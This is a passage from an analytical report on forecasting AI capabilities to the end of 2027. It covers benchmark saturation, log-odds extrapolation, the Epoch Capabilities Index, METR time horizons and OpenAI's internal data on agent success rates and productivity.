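FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of about forty research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, went from nearly untouched to nearly finished in little more than a year. The best model scored about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. The software company Vellum reproduces OpenAI's table from September 2026, which has Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%, Claude Fable 5 at 87.8% and GPT-6 Astra at 97.6%. (Epoch corrected faulty problems in June 2026, so the first and last scores come from slightly different sets.)

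The rise from 5% to 97.6% is a gain of 6.65 in log-odds, and the gain per month is about four times that on Humanity's Last Exam. At that pace, a benchmark score goes from 10% to 90% in nine months, compared with just over three years at the pace of Humanity's Last Exam. Someone who checks a fast benchmark once a year may see a score near the floor and then one near the ceiling, with none in between to extrapolate from.

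Log-odds also become unstable near a perfect score. On a test of 41 problems, one lucky attempt could raise a model's score from 39 to 40, a gain of 0.7 in log-odds, which is as much as six months of progress on Humanity's Last Exam.

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the harness can affect a score. The benchmark puts a model into small game-like environments without explaining the rules. On its launch day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. OpenAI cited the higher score and described the benchmark as saturated. The two results differ by 6.4 in log-odds, nearly three times the gain on Humanity's Last Exam over 20 months. A forecaster who switches between harnesses will mistake software changes for model progress. The standard harness is the better choice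 for a trend because it treats all developers' models alike, while the other shows what the model can do with software built for it.

Some of the 500 real programming problems in SWE-bench Verified have tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had this flaw. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solves every problem correctly might score no more than about 84%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, so a higher score could reflect memory rather than skill. On a benchmark like this, gains near the top of the S-curve are weak evidence of better programming.

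### Benchmarks with room left for 2027

Several benchmarks in Journal du Net's comparison could still measure progress in 2027. The last column below shows their projected scores if the log-odds rise as fast as on Humanity's Last Exam.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Higher of the two models' scores, September 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | automating business processes | 41.4% | 80% |
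| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | programming by typed commands | 57.9% | 89% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | scientific computing | 64.6% | 91% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer | 72.9% | 94% |

The assumed pace could easily be wrong. If AutomationBench scores rose as fast as scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, they would reach 90% in about February 2027, but at the pace of Humanity's Last Exam they would take until mid-2028. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 points higher on Terminal-Bench-Science in November than GPT-6 Astra did in September. Two scores from one developer are weak evidence of a trend, but if that pace continued, scores would pass 90% in June 2027.

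Test conditions also matter when comparing scores. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. The percentages alone don't reflect the gain in speed. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, the scores being compared cover different numbers of tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Claude Fable 5.2's covers only 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model took over. If those nine were unusually hard or easy, the reported gap of 5.5 points would be inaccurate.

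Some tests measure abilities that the main benchmarks don't. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether a model improves with experience, and models struggled with it. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI will become more general in 2027, rather than better at code and mathematics, would learn more from a test like this than from another programming benchmark. But a new test has no history to extrapolate, and the most informative benchmarks for 2027 may well have only a few months of data.

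### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Since single benchmarks stay useful for only a year or two, a longer trend has to combine many of them. The simplest way is to average their scores, but the average then depends on which tests are included. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* recounts that the company Artificial Analysis changed its index twice within about a week in September 2026. In the first version, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. After the company removed a saturated science test and added harder ones, they scored 55 and 57. In the third version both scored 53, although the models hadn't changed.

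Such an index can still rank models scored on the same version, but it shows a trend only if its maker re-scores the old models with each new version. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, switched from the Artificial Analysis index to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in November 2026 because the next version of the Artificial Analysis index covered only the newest models.

The ECI avoids averaging. Its model of a test result is

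score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's *discrimination*, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve again. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a discrimination of 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%, so those two scores put the models three units apart.

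Epoch has only the scores, so it looks for the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and discriminations that together best reproduce them. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common, but models from the years between took some of the old tests and some of the new ones, which lets Epoch place them all on one scale. The overlap is limited, however. Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* reports that the index uses about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and that the typical model has taken only a minority of the tests.

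The equation would fit just as well if Epoch added the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if it stretched the scale and shrank the discriminations to match. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 150 isn't "15% better" than 130. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the Epoch AI paper that introduced the method, used a different scale, on which the frontier gained about 0.6 units a year. That is the same as the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which is about 12 points on today's scale.

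The equation also helps explain why some benchmarks saturate much faster than others. If capability rises by 14 ECI points a year, the log-odds on a benchmark rise by 14 × α_b. The log-odds on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 1.4 a year, which implies a discrimination (α_b) of 0.1 per point, and those on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by 5.7, which implies 0.4. The rise on FrontierMath may be faster because its problems lie closer together in difficulty, so that a model able to solve some of them is nearly able to solve the rest. It doesn't have to mean that AI improved four times as fast at mathematics as at other subjects.

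### The trend in the index, and where it leads

Epoch AI lists the models that set a new record on release. The table shows some of them, along with GPT-6 Astra, which came out just after Epoch fitted its trend.

| Record model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by convention |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
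| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

Epoch AI fits one straight line to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and another to non-reasoning models. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and the frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year. The line for non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch analysis split the record at April 2024 instead and found gains of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after.

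Comparing just two scores would be a poor substitute for the fitted line, because the result can change sharply with the date chosen. No model set a new record between 9 June and the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Comparing the best model available with the best from December 2025 would have given a growth rate of 10 points a year on 2 September and 16 points a year on 3 September.

In a small test of the trend line, GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 fell well within the predicted range. Epoch had fitted the line to models released up to June, and it predicted 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8.

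OpenAI keeps its own version of the index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that on this version the frontier has advanced by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, and that OpenAI cautions that its models score higher there than on the original. The company's choice of tests may explain little of the faster growth, however. Epoch's own values, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra, rise by nearly 16 points a year, so most of the difference could come from the shorter period. (Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, shows faster growth for that company's models, some of which had been catching up with the frontier.)

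Sixteen months separate the release of GPT-6 Astra from the end of 2027. Starting from 167, the three rates give:

| Points per year | End of June 2027 | End of December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 178.5 | 186 |
| 15 | 179 | 187 |
| 16.4 | 180.5 | 189 |

Extrapolating from Epoch's trend line rather than from the newest model gives about 184 for December 2027. These forecasts agree much more closely than those for the time horizon, but they leave out most of the uncertainty. Epoch's prediction interval for a record model on 1 January 2027 is 166 to 176. If the interval keeps widening at the same rate, it will be about 179 to 193 by the end of 2027. That range still assumes that the linear trend continues.

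On a benchmark where GPT-6 Astra scores 50%, a model 20 points higher on the capability index should score 88% if scores rise with capability as steeply as they do on Humanity's Last Exam. If they rise as steeply as on FrontierMath Tier 4, the model should score practically 100%. By this estimate, many of the tests that now separate the best models would be of little use by the end of 2027.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

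A change in the slope would cause a much larger forecast error than the choice between 14 and 16 points. Extending the trend line for non-reasoning models to September 2026 gives a score of only 145. GPT-6 Astra scored 22 points higher, a gain that would have taken more than three additional years at the older pace.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up or whether one steady trend could explain the record. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line. The others included separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with one bend, a quadratic curve, an exponential and a hyperbola.

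A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a rigid one, so Epoch judged the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the first few models, measured the error in its predictions for later models, then added one more model and repeated the process. This is called *expanding-window cross-validation*, and it resembles what a forecaster does. Epoch decided in advance that its main criterion would be the average error over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that a burst of small releases would not look like faster progress.

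On the three measures that had accelerated, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in recent training. It also had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, so a real change in pace might not have shown up.

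The most important result for 2027 is that several curves that keep accelerating predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch could not settle which to use. Lines and accelerating curves can stay close together for six months and then separate, so a test based mainly on six-month errors offers little guidance on which to trust over sixteen months. The straight line is a reasonable central case because it predicted best and GPT-6 Astra later scored near it. The accelerating curves belong in the upper part of the range.

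### Converting index points into hours

Forecasters like to translate ECI points into time horizons, since hours are easier to picture. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, describes a common rule of thumb: among the models that METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The doubling time in months is then

12 × 5 / (ECI points per year)

or 4.3 months at 14 points a year, 4 months at 15, and 3.7 months at 16.4. METR's measured values for the 50% horizon include 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and the 3.6 months in press accounts of its November update, so the rule gives sensible results. That is only weak confirmation, though, because the rule comes from METR's measurements in the first place.

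The ECI forecasts add 19 to 22 points between GPT-6 Astra and the end of 2027, which would double the 80% horizon about four times, multiplying it by 13 to 20. The starting point is less certain. Naam calculates from OpenAI's records that its agents complete about 80% of real research tasks that take a person 16 minutes. He finds that the horizon converted from ECI is 33 times as long, or about nine hours in autumn 2026. The forecast growth would raise that to 115 to 180 hours at the end of 2027. For Google's agents, the observed horizon is nine minutes and the converted estimate is 41 times as long. The conversion evidently predicts how a model would do on METR's tasks, but it can be badly wrong about other work.

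Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, allowed a test of a conversion from index scores to time horizons on a model that METR had not yet measured. It scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's AECI than Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. By one of Anthropic's estimates, progress since Opus 4.6 had been 4.28 times as fast as before, so those two months were equivalent to about 8.6 months at the earlier pace. If the time horizon doubles every three months, that is nearly 2.9 doublings, which would raise Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to 87 hours at 50% success.

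METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" neither confirms nor refutes this prediction, but later evidence suggests that 87 hours was too high. In September, GPT-6 Astra managed tasks of about a working week, or roughly half of 87 hours, on METR's newer suite. It would be surprising if a leading model then had half the horizon of one from April. Because the suite had changed, a firmer conclusion isn't possible.

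The five-point rule does better. At five points per doubling, eight points make 1.6 doublings, or a threefold increase. METR's February estimate for Opus 4.6 at 80% success was 1 hour 3 minutes, so the rule gives a little over three hours for Mythos Preview. Naam's figure is about four hours. Extending the rule to the 50% horizon, for which it wasn't designed, would give 36 hours instead of 87. Forecasts from the same eight points can therefore differ by a factor of more than two, depending on how points are converted to doublings. Such a conversion is useful as a rough check on a measured horizon, but it shouldn't replace the measurement.

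### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024, while METR's time horizon has risen exponentially, which makes progress look explosive rather than steady. Lewis argues that both show essentially the same progress on different scales, and that no available scale measures capability in equal units.

A scale has equal units if a step of one always represents the same amount of the thing measured. Celsius has equal units because going from 20 to 30 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 80 to 90, but a mark on an exam doesn't always represent the same amount of ability. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be odd to call her 50% better, since an exam with different questions could give the same two pupils 9 and 2.

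The ECI's units depend on an assumption that benchmark scores follow a logistic curve as capability rises. Under that curve, the step from 27% to 50% equals one unit and the step from 50% to 88% equals two. Other curves would give other distances. Epoch tried a straight line with its ends cut off in its paper on the method, and Lewis points out that it fitted the data almost exactly as well. He considers this a minor problem in practice, since the choice of curve would change small gaps between models but not the overall shape of the graph.

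He is more worried about the benchmarks. Researchers design them to distinguish between the models available at the time, so the benchmarks change along with the capabilities they measure. The ECI can distinguish a better model from an easier test only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same curve, shifted or stretched for each one. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

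Lewis therefore suggests another explanation for the acceleration in 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which these models do well. He finds that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones. If the new benchmarks tilted the index towards the strengths of the new models, steady progress could have looked like acceleration.

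METR's series may have a similar kink. Roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks in its suite are single short actions, and most of the others require many actions in a row. Suppose a model's success rate on each action rises from 90% to 95%. That is a small gain on a single action, but on a task of ten actions the chance of success rises from 35% to 60%. Scores would therefore climb faster once models moved on to the longer tasks, even if the underlying skill improved at a constant rate. METR's series does speed up at about that point. If Lewis is right, the accelerations in the ECI and the time horizon don't corroborate each other, because the same change in the tests could have caused both. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with low discrimination, showed no acceleration.

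Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may really be more discriminating, and the ECI's equation may correctly account for that. The cause of the change also matters less for forecasting 2027 than for explaining 2024, because the index has kept to its new slope for two years. But if benchmark designers turn from code and mathematics to office work or learning from experience, where models are weaker, the ECI could slow down while progress in programming continues as before.

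The time horizon has a natural unit, the hour, but Lewis doubts that each additional hour represents the same gain in capability. On METR's corrected figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so steady improvement in skill would produce exponential growth in the time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the update was a gain of 1.3 doublings, which sounds more plausible.

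The objection rules out some popular claims, such as that AI will improve twice as much in 2027 as in 2026, unless they specify an index. It largely doesn't affect the ranking of models, and Lewis accepts that people can often tell a large gap from a small one. Forecasts within a single measure also remain valid. For example, we can check whether any model reaches 187 on the ECI by December 2027, even if nobody can say how much capability a point represents. Scores can still be converted into hours too, but these conversions are correlations that need to be checked against new models.

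Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and tests, and Globaia notes that this can shift earlier scores by a few points. A model could therefore reach 187 partly because Epoch had revised the scale. It is safer to predict the gap between two models in the same edition of the table, for example that the best model released by the end of 2027 will score at least 19 points above GPT-6 Astra.

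## How test results translate into work done by deployed systems

Employers want to know how much work a model could finish if it scored 187 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in December 2027. Forecasters had little data on how benchmark scores relate to completed work until September 2026, when OpenAI published success rates for the tasks that its own researchers give to AI agents. Google released a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon. Agents do much worse on these tasks than their benchmark scores suggest, although OpenAI's success rates have risen quickly.

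### Why a test score differs from useful work

A benchmark task comes with all the files the model needs, instructions that specify what counts as a solution, and a program that scores the result. In a workplace, as Lee points out, tasks often depend on other tasks, goals change while people work towards them, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Epoch AI gives an example from AI research, contrasting giving a small model some extra training with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. An agent that does the first perfectly may fail at the second because nobody told it that the team had dropped one of the projects.

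Automatic scoring also passes work that people would reject. Maintainers rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls reliability the key problem with generative AI. Errors accumulate when each task builds on the one before. If an agent gets 87% of its tasks right, a project of five such tasks will go right only about half the time unless someone checks the work along the way.

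Checking takes time, and so does explaining the task. Let T be the time a person would need to do the task alone, r the time it takes to brief the agent and check its work, and p the agent's chance of success. If the person has to start from scratch after a failure, the expected time with an agent is

r + (1 − p) × T

so delegating saves time only if r is less than p × T. The table shows the expected time for a task that would take a person three hours.

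| Time to brief and check | Agent succeeds 46% of the time | Agent succeeds 87% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 h 7 min | 53 min |
| 90 minutes | 3 h 7 min | 1 h 53 min |

With 90 minutes of briefing and checking, the weaker agent makes the person slightly slower, and even a perfect agent would only halve the time. The formula assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. A missed error can do far more harm than the loss of three hours, so a company may refuse to delegate a task even when the average time saved looks good.

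A test can understate an agent's usefulness too. In most tests nobody helps the agent, whereas at work a person can correct it halfway through. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI involved at least one human intervention, according to the September edition of the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). People also learn which tasks agents are good at and stop giving them the others. Some useful work also doesn't resemble benchmark tasks. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took these problems to agents, and one team has stopped holding the sessions.

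### Success rates inside OpenAI

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published a second edition of *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The September edition describes how OpenAI produced its first figures of this kind. An AI classifier estimates how long a person would have needed for each task and looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome remains uncertain and does not plot points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November edition has an updated method and a longer series, as Naam notes, so comparing March with October within that edition is safer than combining figures from both editions.

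These are real tasks, but the measurement has weaknesses that a benchmark doesn't. METR times people on at least some of its tasks, while OpenAI relies on estimates. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably favours tasks with a clear right answer, so the success rates may be a poor guide to work whose quality is hard to judge. The classifier could also count a task as correct just because it was finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to fix.

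Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The next table includes OpenAI's figures for both broad categories, such as communication, and specific tasks, so the rows may overlap. The last column shows what each success rate would be in December 2027 if its log-odds rose as fast as those for two-to-four-hour tasks did between March and October.

| Kind of work | Success rate, autumn 2026 | December 2027 at the same pace | Source |
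|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 97% | OpenAI |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 95% | *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* |
| Communication | 69% | 95% | TechRadar |
| Analysis | 58% | 92% | TechRadar |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | 86% | TechRadar |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 81% | OpenAI |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | 77% | *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* |
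| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% | 73% | OpenAI |

(Inference and serving code runs a finished model for its users.)

Benchmark scores have risen fastest in programming, yet the lowest success rate in the table is for inference code, which is a kind of programming. Inference code has to run fast on particular hardware and fit into a large private system, and a mistake may not show up until many people are using it. If that is why agents struggle with it, the distinction that matters for a forecast is between tasks that an agent can understand and check by itself and tasks that depend on a system it knows only in part, rather than between programming and other work.

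### Extending the series to December 2027

The method from the previous section works here too. A success rate of 23% has log-odds of −1.21 and a rate of 46% has log-odds of −0.16, so the two-to-four-hour series gained 1.05 in seven months. December 2027 is 14 months after October 2026, which is time for another 2.10:

log-odds in December 2027 = −0.16 + 2.10 = 1.94

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.94)) ≈ 87%

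For June 2027, the same line gives 74%.

The series for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose faster, from −1.90 to −0.62. Extending it also gives about 87% for December 2027, after which agents would succeed more often on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. That could happen only if the longer tasks were easier in some other way. More likely, at least one of the slopes is wrong, since each comes from two readings seven months apart.

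Some requests will fail however good the agent is, because they are ambiguous or impossible, or because they depend on a broken tool. If one request in ten is like this, the highest possible success rate is 90%, and the forecast for two-to-four-hour tasks falls from 87% to 82%. If it is one in five, the forecast falls to 75%.

A changing mix of tasks, which OpenAI itself warns about, could cause a larger error. Suppose that in March researchers had asked agents only for inference code, with a success rate of 25%, and that by October 39% of the tasks were monitoring jobs, with a success rate of 79%. The overall rate would then be

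0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25% ≈ 46%

even though the agents had not improved at either kind of work. This invented change in the mix would account for nearly all of the rise that OpenAI reports.

The real change was surely smaller, but some of it went in this direction. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers greatly expanded their use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs, two of the tasks at which agents succeed most often. Sorting tasks by how long they take people doesn't remove the problem, because a person may spend three hours watching a training run but need little skill for most of that time.

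Other changes in the mix of tasks hide progress. OpenAI also found that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. If researchers keep assigning harder work as soon as agents master easier work, the measured success rate could stay near 60% through 2027 even as the agents improve rapidly. A forecast of 87% could therefore prove too high either because the agents were worse than expected or because people gave them harder tasks.

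A company could separate the two explanations by saving the instructions and files from a few hundred requests made in October 2026, then running each new agent on the same set. This private benchmark would be less realistic than live work, since nobody would be there to answer the agent's questions, but the forecaster would know that any change in the score came from the agents.

### Naam's argument about the level

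Naam uses the data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading about real work. His main evidence is that the 80% horizons in these data are only 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the estimates converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure is already generous, because he raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

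His explanation is that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks over messy real ones. He makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that agents can do much less real work today than the tests suggest. The second is that their real abilities are growing more slowly than their test scores, so the gap is widening.

The best reply to the first claim is that METR and the companies measure human time differently. METR times newcomers, who may need up to ten times as long as an expert, whereas an OpenAI researcher asks for help with a project the team knows well. If the companies' estimates assume an expert and the full factor of ten applies, the gaps shrink from 33 and 41 times to about 3 and 4 times. Part of the remaining gap may come from the conversion. Claude Mythos Preview, an older model, had a measured 80% horizon of about four hours, which is 15 times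 Naam's figure for OpenAI rather than 33 times.

This reply is a better defense of the tests than of forecasts based on them, because employers want to know how much time an agent can save their experienced staff. Naam is therefore right that nobody should read a test horizon as a length of ordinary working time.

If the gap stays constant, it only delays the forecast. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap delays it by about 18 months, so agents at the end of 2027 would handle real tasks as long as the converted estimates implied for mid-2026.

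### Naam's argument about growth

If the gap between test results and deployed work is widening, a constant correction won't be enough. Naam finds that the 80% horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Google has published figures for only one period, so readers cannot tell from them how quickly its agents are improving.

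Four months is a short time over which to measure growth. It covers little more than one doubling at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and a change in the mix of tasks could hide that. The choice of an 80% threshold also matters, as shown by a rough calculation that fits the curve METR uses for its time horizons to OpenAI's November figures, using the middle of each band (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time |
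|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The 50% success horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew almost as fast as METR's, but the 80% horizon barely grew. Between March and October, agents' log-odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. Unclear requests and broken tools could produce this pattern, since they cause failures on short tasks too and better models don't remove them.

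The 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the data, though, because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes instead of 16, with a doubling time of under five months. A lower success rate on long tasks would therefore make growth at high reliability look much faster. The 50% horizon would rise only from 2 hours 13 minutes to 2 hours 24 minutes.

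Naam's own estimate is better supported than this because OpenAI's charts show several task lengths month by month. His claim about growth may well be correct for 80% success, but it doesn't show that progress on real work is slow in general. The share of long tasks that agents finish unaided has more than doubled in seven months. For 2027, it seems reasonable to expect agents to move quickly to longer tasks while their reliability on short ones improves more slowly, so people will still have to check much of the work.

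Tools can make up for some of this unreliability. Marcus thinks much of the recent advance probably comes from code interpreters, verification and harnesses rather than from larger models. If an agent can reliably test whether its answer is correct, it can try again after a failure. With a 46% chance of success per attempt, three independent attempts would succeed at least once 84% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because an agent that misunderstands a task tends to misunderstand it on every attempt. Without a reliable test, extra attempts only give a person more answers to check.

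### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, also covers work that has no automatic test. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored these and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

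Designing an evaluation takes a lot of judgement about what is worth measuring, how a model might cheat, and when a high score would mean nothing. A competent design can still be useless to METR if it repeats something the group already does. Many proposals by human researchers probably fail for the same reason, so a score of zero doesn't by itself show how far models are behind people.

A score of 0% also gives a forecaster nothing to extrapolate. Its log-odds are minus infinity, and models that are close to producing a useful evaluation get the same score as models that are nowhere near. Progress from a low starting point can still be fast, as the scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 showed. But training a model to choose a good research direction is harder than training it on mathematics, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right, and even then people may disagree.

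OpenAI's researchers described a similar weakness in the November study, saying they were still better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One researcher who works on pre-training was not at all sure that this advantage would last. High-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what agents write at OpenAI, so the company's usage data contain few examples from which to measure progress in it. If researchers begin to delegate planning in 2027, that will be some evidence that agents have improved at it, though researchers could also be delegating because agents are cheap.

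### From finished tasks to more output

An agent can finish many tasks without adding much to what a company produces. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and how much more valuable their work had become with it. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across METR's three ways of asking about it.

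METR had expected such a difference, because people use AI for tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. The time saved is large, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. If the expected increase of 0.5 a year continued, the factor would be just under 3 at the end of 2027. Over the same period, the test horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete, would grow roughly tenfold every year. Even enthusiastic users therefore expect AI to increase the value of their work far more slowly than the test horizon grows.

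These answers are probably too high. METR recruited people largely through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part, so people with strong views on AI may be over-represented. METR's own staff, who know about earlier research on such misjudgements, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

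In an earlier METR experiment, from early 2025, developers overestimated the time that AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. An error that large would cancel out the smaller gains reported in the survey. A reported 1.4-fold gain means that equally valuable work takes 29% less time, but after correcting for the error, it would take 11% more. A twofold gain would shrink to 1.1-fold. The tools of 2026 are much more capable than those of early 2025, so this correction is probably too large now, but METR has no reliable way to say by how much.

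OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to headcount, the 40% answer would mean that staff think agents make each person about 1.7 times (1 ÷ 0.6) as productive. That is within METR's range, but it is another opinion rather than a measurement of output, and the true factor would be lower if the last few people on a team add less than the first.

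In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices outside customers pay, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. Agents now run for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, up from 0.5 earlier in the data. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. Researchers evidently find agents worth using, but TechRadar cautions that OpenAI's measures of activity don't establish faster scientific progress.

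Few employers could use agents the way OpenAI does. At $2,400 a day, agents for one employee would cost about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's researchers also know unusually well what the models can do, and have colleagues who can adapt the tools to their work. A company with a smaller budget and less experience would probably get less from the same model, unless its tasks are simpler. Forecasts of what deployed systems will do for most customers in 2027 therefore shouldn't treat OpenAI's success rates as typical.

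### Which kinds of work can be forecast for 2027

Gains are most predictable on technical tasks that take up to a few hours, come with complete instructions and produce a result that a person or a program can check quickly. Examples include answering technical questions, watching a running process for faults, analysing well-organised data and writing code that has thorough tests. Agents already complete many such tasks, developers can train models directly on similar ones, and failures usually do little harm. For OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks, 75% to 87% unaided success in December 2027 is a reasonable central range if the mix of tasks stays the same. The two figures differ only in their assumption about impossible requests, so the full uncertainty is wider than this range.

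Forecasts for longer projects in large private systems deserve less confidence. Agents will probably do more of this work in 2027, but the time they save will depend on how well a company documents its systems and how quickly its staff can find mistakes. Test scores contain almost no information about either. A forecast for such work should state how much human help the agent may receive, because an agent that completes a week-long project with ten corrections may be very useful even though it would fail a test of unaided work.

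For work that consists mainly of judgement, such as deciding what to build or which result to believe, there isn't yet a series of past measurements to extrapolate from. A forecaster can still estimate the probability that METR's researchers will find at least one AI-designed evaluation useful by the end of 2027, and a fairly high estimate would be defensible given how many evaluations the models could propose. But a single success would not show that anyone could rely on the models' judgement. To rely on it, people would need either a much higher success rate or a way to identify the good proposals in less time than it takes to write one.

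## Whether computing power, money and training methods can sustain the pace

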